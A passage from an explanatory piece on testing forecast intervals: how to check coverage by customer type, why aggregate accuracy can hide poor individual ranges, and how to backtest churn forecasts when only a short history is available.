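| All customers | 78.2% | 86.4% |

Overall coverage for the 80% ranges looks fine, but coverage is poor for customers with infrequent orders. For those customers, widening the range from 80% to 95% added only about three percentage points of coverage, so most of the misses must have been well outside the 80% range. A company should therefore check coverage separately for each type of customer.

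The problem also appears in public data from Walmart stores. Islam and Mohammed found that 95% ranges from a simple method contained 86% of outcomes for products with smooth demand, 79% for intermittent demand and 68% for lumpy demand.

Good ranges for a company's total sales are also weak evidence that its ranges for individual customers are good. The marketplace's total moved by 7% of its average level in a typical month, compared with 32% for the median customer in the test, because the customers' ups and downs largely canceled out in the total.

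Field Nation gives no forecast for customers with less than 13 months of history, because its basic method compares each month with the same month a year earlier. Islam and Mohammed write that they "would rather return nothing than invent a number". Most of the 5,779 customers in the company's data had less history than that 13-month minimum.

### Backtesting with little history

Suppose the subscription company had only 18 months of records and used the first 12 to make its first forecast. It could then test six forecasts of the next month's churn, or two separate forecasts of the next quarter's, but none of the next year's.

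Six tests can reveal only a serious problem. If the 80% intervals are sound, all six will contain the actual outcome 26% of the time, so a perfect result proves little. If two or fewer contain it, that is a clear warning, because sound intervals would do that badly only about 2% of the time.

The ranges in such a test must include chance variation in how many customers cancel, because the records show actual cancellations, not the underlying churn rate. A range that leaves out this variation will look too narrow even if it describes the underlying rate correctly.

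The company can get more tests by following each month's new customers as a separate group. It might forecast how many of a group of 40 will remain after three months. At 3% churn, an 80% interval would be roughly 34 to 39 people. Fifteen such groups would have three months of results by the end of the records, but they are not 15 independent tests, because the same price change or product fault could affect several groups.

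A backtest is also a poor test of judgment, because managers who set a range for last spring already know what happened, and an AI model may have read about it during training. Backtests can check formulas and ranges calculated from records, but testing ranges that people or AI models choose requires a record of forecasts made before the outcomes were known.

The young company has no past results to check its year-end cash forecast against. Until it does, the managers can test their decision with churn ranges 1.5 to 3 times as wide and use the short backtests to look for errors in the monthly model.
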